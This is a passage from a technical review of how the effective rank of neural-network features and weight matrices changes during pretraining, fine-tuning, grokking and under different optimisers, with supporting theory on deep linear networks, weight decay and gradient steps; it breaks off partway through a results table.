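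### Replications and a contrary result

The closest replication is in *Logic Before Language*, by Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026). They trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens and measured last-token features in nearly the same way. The rank rose and later fell in the lower, middle and upper layers, though at different times and by different amounts. They do not describe an initial collapse, but their checkpoints were about 0.4 billion tokens apart, so a brief collapse could have started and ended before the first one.

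Their main experiment varied what the models trained on before ordinary text. One model first trained on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations, generated by a program from 247 inference rules. Two others first trained on simple algorithms, such as sorting, or on artificial bracket languages. Cheng and colleagues then replaced the input and output layers and trained all the models on text. The table also shows the fraction of its accuracy each model lost when they deleted 40% of its weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

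| Training before text | Mean accuracy on 17 language tasks | Final perplexity | Relative loss after deleting 40% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.183 | 24.7% |
| Algorithms | 76.8% | 11.088 | 31.6% |
| Bracket languages | 80.3% | 11.074 | 22.0% |
| Logical derivations | 87.4% | 11.074 | 14.4% |

The model trained first on logic had the lowest effective rank during the compression phase, and it was also the most accurate and the easiest to prune. The model trained first on bracket languages reached the same perplexity with a higher rank, so models that predict text equally well can have different ranks. These results come from one full training run per condition, and Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model reached 80% accuracy. Training on logic also changes much more than the rank, so the experiment cannot show that the lower rank caused the better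 results.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026) partly replicated this pattern in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They measured the participation ratio of the tokens within a single document, which describes variation inside one text rather than between texts, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. They also found an early fall followed by a rise.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 small OLMo-style models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and varied the amount of data, batch size, weight decay and learning rate. Most of the study concerns a weight matrix, but they also measured last-layer features at the last token. The effective rank of these features hardly varied with the training settings and did not explain differences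 in performance. This suggests that, among small finished models, the rank of the final features is a poor guide to which model is better. It does not contradict the three phases, which describe one model over time.

### Effective rank from the first layer to the last

The rank also changes with depth in a trained model, but published profiles disagree on how. In a transformer, each layer adds an update to a running set of activations called the residual stream. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured the residual stream on 16 million tokens in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Effective rank rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then stayed level through the middle three fifths, except in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it dipped by about 80 dimensions in the middle layers.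 In the last fifth, the updates became up to ten times larger, and in seven of the eight models they used fewer directions.

Lombardo and colleagues suggest that early layers add several candidates for the next token, middle layers narrow these to one, and final layers make that token easy to read out. In deeper models the middle stage was longer, while the other two hardly grew. Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene on the layers to test this interpretation.

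*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) found nearly the opposite profile in 14 models from four families, with effective rank falling to a minimum at an interior layer and then rising again. In Pythia the profile was almost flat before training, so the minimum develops during training. Eliasof measured how the tokens of a single multiple-choice prompt differ from one another, whereas Lombardo and colleagues used a large, varied collection of text. In Qwen2.5-7B the minimum came about 11% of the way through the network, but the correct answer was easiest to read out at about 74%.

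A single token may explain much of the dip. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied models in which the first token's activation vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Let $M$ be its squared length, $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\rho$ the average squared cosine between those tokens and the first, weighted by their squared lengths. The sum of all tokens' squared coordinates along the first token's direction is $M+\rho R$, and the largest eigenvalue of the uncentred Gram matrix cannot be smaller than this. Its share of the total is therefore at least

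$$\frac{M+\rho R}{M+R}.$$

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens with orthogonal activation vectors of equal length. The entropy rank computed from the eigenvalues is 200. If the first vector becomes 100 times longer, the rank drops to 1.2, although the other 199 vectors are as varied as before.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this by blocking the update that gives the first token its large norm. In LLaMA3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum normally fell to about 0.02 in the middle layers, but it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 with the update blocked. In Pythia, the large norm and the dip in entropy appeared together at around step 1,000 and lasted for the rest of training. This dip does not explain the phases that Li and colleagues found, because their last-token measurements leave out the first token.

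Song and colleagues excluded the first few tokens and any others with unusually long vectors. In eight trained models, they found that the participation ratio rose only slightly and then declined gradually, with no deep dip. That fits the first-token explanation. Eliasof reports that vector lengths affect the size of the dip more than its position. Repeating the measurements without the first token would show how much of the dip remains.

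Researchers also disagree about whether the compressed layers have the best features. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that tasks which use the activations as a summary of a text work best in those layers. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations near the dip depended most on which words a text contained and did poorly on semantic tests. The later expansion seemed to matter more for meaning.

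### Changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to make it useful. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example responses to instructions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program verifies as correct, such as solutions to maths problems. Li and colleagues followed Tülu-3.1 8B through these three methods in that order. The effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR.

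They associate the expansion with a loss of robustness, but the evidence is indirect. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned model's loss on similar conversations kept improving, while its loss on a different set of instructions levelled off or became slightly worse. They also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on that second set and had another language model compare the two versions' responses. The version trained on conversations won 14% of comparisons when it started from early checkpoints and 9% when it started from later ones. This suggests that longer pretraining made the model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. However, the experiment varied the length of pretraining, and the rank rose along with it, so it does not test whether the expansion during fine-tuning reduces robustness.

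For RLVR, Li and colleagues assessed the diversity of answers with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose model A solves half the problems almost every time and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem in 1% of attempts. A scores 50% at both $k=16$ and $k=256$, but B rises from 15% to 92%. They found a milder version of this contrast on competition maths problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than its predecessor at $k=16$ but lower at $k=256$. The lower rank accompanied less varied answers, but rewarding a narrow set of answers could cause both.

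Fine-tuning does not always increase the effective rank of the features. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, turning each value into one of 1,024 tokens. They computed the entropy rank from covariance eigenvalues, leaving out the first position, and averaged it over all 28 layers.

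| Starting point | Input | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on language | Time series | about 50 | about 27 |
| Pretrained on language | Ordinary text | about 165 | about 25 |
| Random weights | Time series | about 440 | about 10, within 500 steps |

The average does not show how the layers differed. In the pretrained model, the rank rose in the middle layers and fell in the early and late ones, whereas in the randomly initialised model it fell almost everywhere. The randomly initialised model also needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the pretrained one to reach the same forecasting error. The large fall in rank on ordinary text came with much worse text prediction, so in that case compression accompanied forgetting.

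The toy model does not readily explain this compression, because there are only as many possible values as neurons in each layer (1,024), and Roger and colleagues used a different loss. The contrast with Tülu more likely comes from the training data, since instruction data covers many subjects and kinds of response, while forecasting is a single narrow task. This explanation is still a guess, because each study included only one model.

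## Measuring the weight matrices instead of the features

Researchers often compute the effective rank of a layer's weight matrix $W$ instead of its feature matrix. This needs no data, so a downloaded model is enough, and there are no inputs to choose or sampling biases to correct. The result also matters for compression, because a low-rank matrix can be stored as the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs, $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs and rank $r$, *LRCC* (2026), on compressing language models, notes that this saves computation only if

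$$r<\frac{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}{d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}}.$$

For a square matrix, the rank must therefore be below half the width.

### Why weight rank and feature rank can differ

Let $K$ be the Gram matrix of a layer's inputs divided by their number. A linear layer turns it into $WKW^\top$, as *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) writes it. If the inputs spread equally in all directions, the outputs have the same stable rank as $W$. Otherwise they may not. Suppose most of the inputs' variation lies along one axis:

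$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

$W_1$ has stable rank 2, but its outputs have stable rank 1.01. $W_2$ has stable rank 1.01, but it amplifies the direction in which the inputs are weak, so its outputs have stable rank 2.

A nonlinearity can also raise the rank. In the earlier three-neuron example, $W$ had rank 2, but $F$ had rank 3 because the ReLU set an activation to zero for one input. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) reports the same effect in a real network. Even with a layer's weighted sums forced down to rank 100, its activations had full rank, and their first 100 directions explained only 94% of the variance.

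*Lillama* (2024) reports that the features of pretrained transformers tend to be closer to low-rank than the weights. Both *Lillama* and *LRCC* therefore look for a low-rank matrix that reproduces the layer's outputs on sample inputs, rather than one close to the weight matrix $W$. Such a matrix can omit a direction of $W$ with a large singular value if the inputs have only small components along it.

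### Final weights and learned changes

The final weights are the initial weights $W_0$ plus the change $\Delta W$ from training. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent normal numbers with variance 1/1,000 has singular values between about 0 and 2, and its entropy rank, computed from its singular values, is about 805. If training adds a rank-one change with singular value 10, the entropy rank falls only to about 793. Someone looking only at the final weights might conclude that the layer uses hundreds of directions, although it learned only one.

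Subtracting $W_0$ solves this problem if the initial weights are available and training did not shrink them. Weight decay does shrink them, so $\Delta W$ then also contains a negative multiple of $W_0$, which has full rank. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the random part from the trained weights alone and removes it. In a ResNet-34, this part faded within about ten epochs, but on CIFAR-100 it remained significant later in training.

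### Weight spectra during ordinary training

The broadest study of how weight spectra change is Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They followed a convolutional image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. In all four, the largest singular values grew disproportionately and the effective rank of nearly every weight matrix fell. Stronger weight decay lowered it further. The large directions also mattered more to the networks, which still performed almost as well after the researchers removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last.

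Their printed formula divides the entropy of the singular values by the matrix's rank, without taking the exponential, so its values depend on the matrix's size. A perfectly flat spectrum scores 0.065 for a matrix with 64 singular values and 0.012 for one with 512. Changes over time within one matrix are meaningful, but differences between layers of different sizes may not be.

They also trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. Both networks fitted the training set perfectly, but the middle layers' weights had much higher rank when the labels were random. In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reports similar results for a VGG network and a speech recogniser, although the speech recogniser did not fit the random labels perfectly. By contrast, Nam and colleagues found that a ResNet-18's last-layer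 features concentrated on ten directions whether or not the labels were shuffled. Memorising may require many directions in the middle of a network even if the final features form ten tight clusters, but nobody in these studies measured both the middle layers' weight rank and the last-layer features in the same network.

Yunis concludes that, very roughly, lower rank goes with better generalisation until the rank is so low that performance collapses. The 2024 paper is more cautious and notes that high-rank solutions might generalise too.

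### Grokking

In grokking, a network's test accuracy jumps long after it has memorised its training data, so researchers can see which of the two events a change in rank accompanies. In a standard task, the network learns addition modulo 97 (so 60 and 50 give 13) from about a third of all pairs. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers on this task in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. All of them fitted the training pairs within 250 steps, but those that grokked took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy.

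*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures the complexity of a network's weights by how far they can be compressed, and reports that this complexity rises during memorisation and falls as the network generalises. Yunis and colleagues found that low-rank weights appeared precisely when the validation loss (the loss on held-out data) dropped.

Later work disputes that timing. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) followed the embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a vector, for up to 200,000 steps. Two other studies measured features instead of weights. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used the covariance of the last hidden layer, and *Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024) used a thresholded rank in every layer of a network trained on MNIST.

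| Study | Matrix and network | Definition of the jump | Timing of the fall in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis and colleagues | All weights, one-layer transformer | Drop in validation loss | At the same time |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Weights into the fully connected block, one-layer transformer | 95% test accuracy | Steepest about 900 steps later |
| Truong | Embedding weights, fully connected network | 90% test accuracy | Nearly complete 17,000 to 18,000 steps later |
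| Truong | Embedding weights, transformer without layer normalisation | 90% test accuracy | 87% complete at the jump |
| Truong | Embedding weights, transformer with layer normalisation | 90% test accuracy | 25% complete at the jump |
| Truong and colleagues | Features, one-layer transformer | 99% test accuracy | Crosses a threshold about 1,020 steps earlier |
| Fan and colleagues | Features, 12-layer fully connected network | Start of the rise in test accuracy | Starts at about the same time |

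Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of when rank falls, since the start, steepest point and end of a single fall can be thousands of steps apart. But Truong's two transformers differed only in layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations to a standard size. Although that comparison used few random seeds, it suggests weight rank and test accuracy don't change in a fixed order.

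The rank at the jump can also be far from its final value. In some of Truong's fully connected networks, it fell from about 50 at the jump to about 7 at the end of training. Networks trained with two different limits on the weight norm had ranks of 46 and 48 at the jump but finished at about 42 and 12.

The features seem to change earlier than the weights, but a fall in their rank is not enough for grokking. Truong and colleagues saw the same fall in fully connected networks that never generalised. In the transformers, they mixed the representations to keep the entropy from collapsing, which delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. This is evidence that the concentrated features matter, although the mixing could also have slowed learning by blurring the information in them. Test accuracy can also improve while feature rank rises. When Fan and colleagues used 7,000 training images, test accuracy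 rose in two stages, and feature rank increased during the first and decreased during the second.

#### Does low weight rank cause the jump?

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that low rank is a sign of grokking, not its cause. They tested whether imposing low rank early makes networks grok sooner. To do this, they wrote a weight matrix as a product of two thinner matrices, which caps its rank throughout training. Factoring a matrix also changes how the optimiser moves, so they compared each capped matrix with a product that could reach full rank. None of the caps they tried on the weights into the fully connected block (32, 24 and 16) made networks grok sooner on average, although trained networks needed at most 13 directions per matrix to keep their outputs within 10%. Capping the embedding matrix stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking.

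The experiment is good evidence against the idea that fewer available directions speed up grokking. It is weaker evidence about gradual pressure towards low rank, because a network may need spare directions during training even if its final solution uses few. The preliminary draft *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) applied such pressure by subtracting the same amount from every singular value at each step, which removes small ones first. The stable rank of the query and key matrices, which control attention between tokens, fell from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps. Test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps, while under ordinary weight decay it was still below 50%. However, Li did not report results over multiple seeds, and a related penalty delayed grokking in Mehendale and Chopra's fully connected network. The effect of low-rank pressure probably depends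 on the architecture and on which matrices receive it.

#### Falls in rank with little to do with generalisation

Weight rank can keep changing after test accuracy reaches 100%. Mehendale and Chopra continued training fully connected networks from step 20,000 with different values of $\epsilon$, a small constant that the AdamW optimiser (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) uses to avoid dividing by zero. By step 100,000, the first layer's entropy rank was 117.8 with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and 94.7 with $\epsilon=10^{-9}$. In these networks, stronger weight decay also made the late fall in rank smaller, the opposite of the usual pattern.

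The number of directions needed to preserve accuracy can fall without any compression. Shortly before the jump, the same networks needed about 119 of the first layer's 128 directions to keep 99% of their test accuracy. By step 20,000 they needed only 65, but keeping the outputs within 10% took about 122 directions at both times. The gap between the correct answer's output and the others had grown, so deleting directions changed the outputs without changing which answer ranked first.

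### Muon and Adam

The optimiser can change weight rank more directly. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, averages recent gradients for each weight matrix and then sets all the singular values of this average close to 1, so each step moves the weights by about the same amount in every singular direction. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which can leave a few directions dominant.

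Muon usually produces flatter weight spectra than Adam. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found this in transformers from the start of training, using entropy, effective rank and other measures averaged over ten seeds. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found the same for the query, key and value matrices of a language model.

Muon can also raise the effective rank of the features. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that the effective rank of GPT-2's features, averaged across 12 layers, was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. For a small vision transformer, the averages were 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) measured both weights and features in a network that classifies 3D shapes. Both had higher effective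 rank with Muon, and the effective rank of the last layer's features was about twice as high.

Results with the Muon optimiser suggest that neither lower nor higher weight rank is better in general. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a small language model trained with Muon kept a higher stable rank and reached a lower validation loss than one trained with AdamW, whose rank collapsed. In a matched experiment with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Muon again preserved the rank, but AdamW performed better. *HTMuon* (2026) reports that making the singular values of Muon's updates exactly equal worked less well than the usual approximation, perhaps because directions with small singular values contain more noise.

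None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rank, because Muon changes every update. The better language models trained with Muon may have flat spectra as a by-product of whatever makes them train well. Yunis and colleagues' pattern could still hold among networks trained with similar optimisers and settings, but weight rank is a poor way to compare networks trained with different optimisers.

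### Predicting performance from weights alone

The idea of judging a network from its weights is older than the work on Muon. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ with those of random matrices, in large pretrained image networks and in small ones trained from scratch. They argued that training regularises the weights by itself, even without an explicit penalty. In large, well-trained networks they found heavy tails, with the density of large eigenvalues falling roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. Martin and others later used the exponent $\alpha$ as a predictor of quality. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, in which a few directions dominate more strongly. (If the $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-b}$, then $\alpha=1+1/b$, so this exponent runs in the opposite direction to the one that Li and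 colleagues fitted to features.)

Jaegerman and colleagues looked for measures that can be computed separately for each layer, to help tune layers one at a time. On a public collection of image classifiers that differed in the widths of five layers, some measures had rank correlations of 0.9 or more with test accuracy or the generalisation gap. When the networks differed in their types of layers instead, no correlation exceeded 0.5. Width probably explains part of this difference, since a layer with 64 channels can have a higher rank than one with eight, and wider networks are often more accurate.

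They then trained 6,720 networks with layers of 40 or 48 channels, varying the learning rate, weight decay and optimiser. Among those trained with Adam on CIFAR-10, networks with higher weight effective rank had both higher test accuracy and a larger generalisation gap. Test accuracy levelled off at high rank, but the gap kept growing because training accuracy continued to rise. Removing the estimated initialisation noise weakened the correlations.

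Prakash and Martin (2025) later gave the spectral exponent a harder test, using grokking. They trained a network for about ten million steps, far beyond the point where it generalised, and its test accuracy eventually collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. According to Truong and colleagues, the exponent identified this late failure and competing measures did not. This is a real success for a measure that needs no data, but detecting an unusual failure after extremely long training is little evidence that the exponent can rank ordinary networks by accuracy.

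## Why gradient training lowers effective rank

The usual training losses contain no term for rank, so if training lowers effective rank, the cause must be the way layers multiply together, weight decay, the optimiser's steps or the labels. Theorists have derived a fall in rank from each of these causes in simplified networks, many of them linear, but their results differ on when rank should fall and how far.

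### Large singular values grow faster in deep products

A deep linear network has no nonlinearities, so its $N$ weight matrices act as a single matrix $W=W_N\cdots W_1$. The extra layers change how gradient descent updates $W$, but they don't let the network represent any new functions.

Suppose each layer is one positive number $w_j$, and let $\sigma$ be their product. Let $g$ be the pressure on $\sigma$, meaning how fast the loss falls as $\sigma$ rises. By the chain rule, $w_j$ grows at a rate of $g$ times the product of the other weights. If all the weights are equal, that product is $\sigma^{(N-1)/N}$. Growth in $w_j$ then raises $\sigma$ by the same factor again, and all $N$ layers contribute, so

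$$\dot\sigma=N\,\sigma^{\,2-2/N}\,g.$$

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) proved that every singular value of a deep linear network obeys this equation, where $g$ depends on how well the gradient lines up with that singular direction. The proof assumes very small steps and a balanced start, in which $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1}=W_jW_j^\top$ for neighbouring layers. Small random weights roughly satisfy the balance condition.

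The table follows two singular values, 0.1 and 0.01, under equal and constant pressure. Their entropy rank, computed on singular values, starts at 1.36.

| Depth $N$ | Initial ratio of growth rates | Smaller value when the larger reaches 1 | Entropy rank at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 0.024 | 1.12 |

Suppose the gradient pushes equally on both values. With one layer, they grow by equal amounts and the effective rank rises. With two layers, they grow by equal percentages and the effective rank stays the same. With three or more layers, the larger value grows by a larger percentage and the effective rank falls.

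Two layers can still lower the rank if the pressures differ. Suppose two singular values start at 0.001 and one has twice the pressure of the other. When the first reaches 1, the second is about 0.03. If both start at 0.000001, the second is 0.001 at that point. Starting small therefore makes the network learn directions nearly one at a time. If a few directions are enough to fit the data, the gradient vanishes while the rest are still close to zero. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites a proof that linear networks follow this greedy path when the initial weights are small enough.

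The standard test is matrix completion, in which the network must recover a matrix from some of its entries. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, deeper products recovered low-rank matrices more accurately, and their solutions had lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values).

In a balanced linear network, these results about the whole input-output matrix also apply to the features. Each layer has singular values $\sigma_i^{1/N}$, so if the inputs are orthonormal, the features after layer $l$ have singular values $\sigma_i^{l/N}$. For a four-layer network with overall singular values 1 and 0.01, the smaller singular value of the features shrinks from 0.32 after the first layer to 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01. Effective rank therefore falls with depth, and it falls most in networks whose overall matrix is close to low-rank.

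Fewer proofs exist for nonlinear networks. Razin extended the result to some networks with polynomial nonlinearities, where the relevant quantity is the rank of a tensor (an array with more than two axes). This rank is the number of simple product terms needed to build the tensor. He also found that predictors of very low tensor rank can fit standard image datasets. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) studies low-rank dynamics in fully connected networks with other smooth nonlinearities.

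### Rank can fall while every norm grows

An older conjecture held that gradient descent on a product of matrices finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Low rank would then be a by-product, because a small nuclear norm tends to go with few nonzero singular values. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a counterexample with a single missing entry $x$:

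$$W=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $x=0$, both singular values are 1, so the nuclear norm is 2 and the entropy rank is 2. At $x=10$, the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the nuclear norm is 10.2 and the entropy rank is 1.06. Minimising the nuclear norm gives $x=0$, while minimising effective rank sends $x$ to infinity.

With two or more layers, a singular value's growth rate vanishes as the value approaches zero, so it never crosses zero and the determinant keeps its initial sign. Every matrix that fits the three known entries has determinant −1. If the determinant starts positive, then $W_{11}W_{22}>W_{12}W_{21}$ throughout training. As $W_{12}W_{21}$ approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, $W_{11}$ must grow without limit. Razin and Cohen proved that every norm then diverges as the loss approaches zero, while the effective rank falls towards 1.

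For common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half the time, and the theorem covers only those cases. If the bottom-right entry is a small nonzero number instead of 0, the norms can stay finite but still end up far above their minimum. The example rules out norm minimisation as a general explanation of what training does. It does not show that minimising rank gives better predictions, because a very large value for the missing entry is right only if the true matrix is close to rank one.

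### Weight decay as a penalty on rank

Weight decay adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. In a product of matrices, this penalises the overall matrix in a different way. To make a singular value $\sigma$ from $N$ numbers with the smallest sum of squares, one should set all of them to $\sigma^{1/N}$, at a cost of $N\sigma^{2/N}$. Aligning the layers' singular directions allows the same split for every singular value at once, and no other arrangement is cheaper. The smallest total squared weight that produces $W$ is therefore

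$$R_N(W)=N\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/N}.$$

The matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0.707, 0.707) have the same sum of squared entries, but as a linear network gets deeper, the minimum sum of squared weights it needs to represent the second matrix grows relative to the minimum for the first.

| Number of factors $N$ | Cost of diag(1, 0) | Cost of diag(0.707, 0.707) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
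| 4 | 4 | 6.73 | 1.68 |
| Very large | about $N$ | about $2N$ | 2 |

With two factors, the cost is twice the nuclear norm. With a large number $N$ of factors, it is close to $N$ times the rank. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) gives the next term in the expansion, twice the logarithm of the product of the nonzero singular values. In a very deep network, weight decay therefore favours the lowest rank first and, among matrices of that rank, the one whose nonzero singular values have the smallest product.

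With more than two factors, the penalty is not convex, so training can settle at local minima whose rank is too high. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) shows that in linear networks, the noise in SGD always gives it some chance of jumping to a lower-rank minimum, and that it has no chance of jumping back. The chance of jumping to lower rank may be too small to matter in a training run of ordinary length.

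Similar penalties appear in some nonlinear networks. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) adds linear layers before a single ReLU layer and obtains the same kind of penalty on the product of the matrices before the ReLU. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) extends the bias to infinitely deep nonlinear networks, using a definition of rank for piecewise linear functions. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) finds that the penalty in nonlinear networks also changes with depth and loses convexity. Yunis calls the settings of many such proofs idealised.

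Even a shallow transformer contains a product of two weight matrices, because its attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices. Weight decay on both matrices amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) credits this result to earlier work and notes that it does not establish a link to generalisation. The effect on rank can be weak at ordinary settings. In the language models of *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the rank of the query-key product fell steadily as weight decay increased. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank, but at the default of 0.1 the product stayed close to full rank.

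Weight decay alone multiplies every weight by the same factor, which leaves the effective rank of each matrix unchanged. The rank falls when the loss gradient restores the useful directions while weight decay shrinks the others. Nam and colleagues trained a network with strong weight decay and a learning rate of only $10^{-6}$. The sum of squared weights fell from about 3,100 to 0.00002, but accuracy stayed at 10%. Their score for the last layer's features, which is near 0 when the features occupy only the directions needed for the output, rose from 0.59 to its maximum of 1.

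Normalisation can remove the restoring gradient, because it makes the loss insensitive to the overall size of a layer's weights. Li argues that once the gradients vanish, weight decay in such layers changes only the overall size of the weight matrix. This applies to transformers that normalise their queries and keys, and it motivated Li's decay rule, which removes small singular values first.

### Small batches and forgotten updates

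Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, found a way for weight decay to limit rank without any assumption about the data. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column of error signals times a row of inputs, which is a matrix of rank one. A batch of $B$ examples therefore gives a gradient of rank at most $B$. With learning rate $\mu$ and weight decay $\lambda$, unrolling the last $n$ steps gives

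$$W_T=(1-2\mu\lambda)^n\,W_{T-n}-\mu\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-2\mu\lambda)^{j-1}G_{T-j},$$

where $G_t$ is the batch gradient at step $t$. The sum has rank at most $nB$. The other term contains the initial weights and all the older updates, and it shrinks exponentially with $n$. If the norm of the weights settles down, then after enough training the matrix, scaled to norm 1, is within $\epsilon$ of a matrix of rank at most

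$$r=\frac{B\log(2/\epsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

For a convolutional layer, this limit must be multiplied by the number of image patches the layer processes. The limit does not depend on the layer's width, but it is usually very loose. A batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005 give a limit of 3.8 million for $\epsilon=0.1$, far more than the width of any ordinary layer. To get below a width of 10,000, Galanti and colleagues used batches of six images, a weight decay of 0.008 and $\epsilon=0.3$, which gave a limit of about 7,100.

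The formula does predict the right trends. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and counted how many singular values in each weight matrix exceeded a thousandth of that matrix's largest. The average count fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference. VGG-16 and a small vision transformer showed similar trends.

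Among networks that fitted the training set perfectly, smaller batches gave both lower rank and higher test accuracy. But smaller batches also add noise to every step, so this does not show that the lower rank improved accuracy. Galanti and colleagues call the effect of lower rank on generalisation marginal. The argument also relies on SGD's update rule, whereas Adam's rescaling can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank update.

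### One large gradient step

The labels can concentrate the weights much faster. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed the first gradient step on the hidden weights of a two-layer network with squared loss. The outputs start near zero, so the error on example $j$ is roughly its label $y_j$. Neuron $i$, with incoming weights $w_i$ and output weight $a_i$, therefore moves in the direction

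$$a_i\sum_j y_j\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x_j)\,x_j,$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinearity. The slope differs between examples, but its average is about the same for every neuron, and the deviations largely cancel in the sum. Every neuron therefore moves along nearly the same direction, $\sum_j y_jx_j$, by an amount proportional to $a_i$. The whole update is close to a matrix of rank one, and the relative error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples. A classifier with $C$ outputs gets one such piece per class. With cross-entropy loss these pieces span at most $C-1$ directions, because the errors on each example sum to zero over the classes.

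The learning rate determines whether this changes the spectrum. In a layer with as many neurons as inputs, the initial singular values lie between 0 and 2. Let $\theta$ be the size of the rank-one update, which is proportional to the learning rate. The largest singular value stays at 2 if $\theta$ is at most 1 and rises to $\theta+1/\theta$ if $\theta$ is greater than 1, while the others hardly change.

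For 1,000 neurons and $\theta=2$, the largest singular value of the weights is 2.5. Their stable rank falls from 250 to about 161, but their participation ratio falls only from 500 to 496. If the learning rate is large enough to make the update as big as the initial matrix, the participation ratio drops to about 4. Ba and colleagues proved that, for a class of nonlinearities, the spike also appears in the expected Gram matrix of the features. In simulations, the leading feature direction correlated with the labels.

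The spike can improve predictions. One gradient step at the smaller learning rates analysed improved on random features but could not beat the best linear model of the inputs. A larger step could beat that linear model for some targets. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, a smooth nonlinearity, and output weights that stay fixed during the step.

In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) trained such networks for longer, using 1,500 neurons and 2,000 synthetic examples with 1,000 inputs each.

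| Training | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5.0 | Unchanged | 0.364 |
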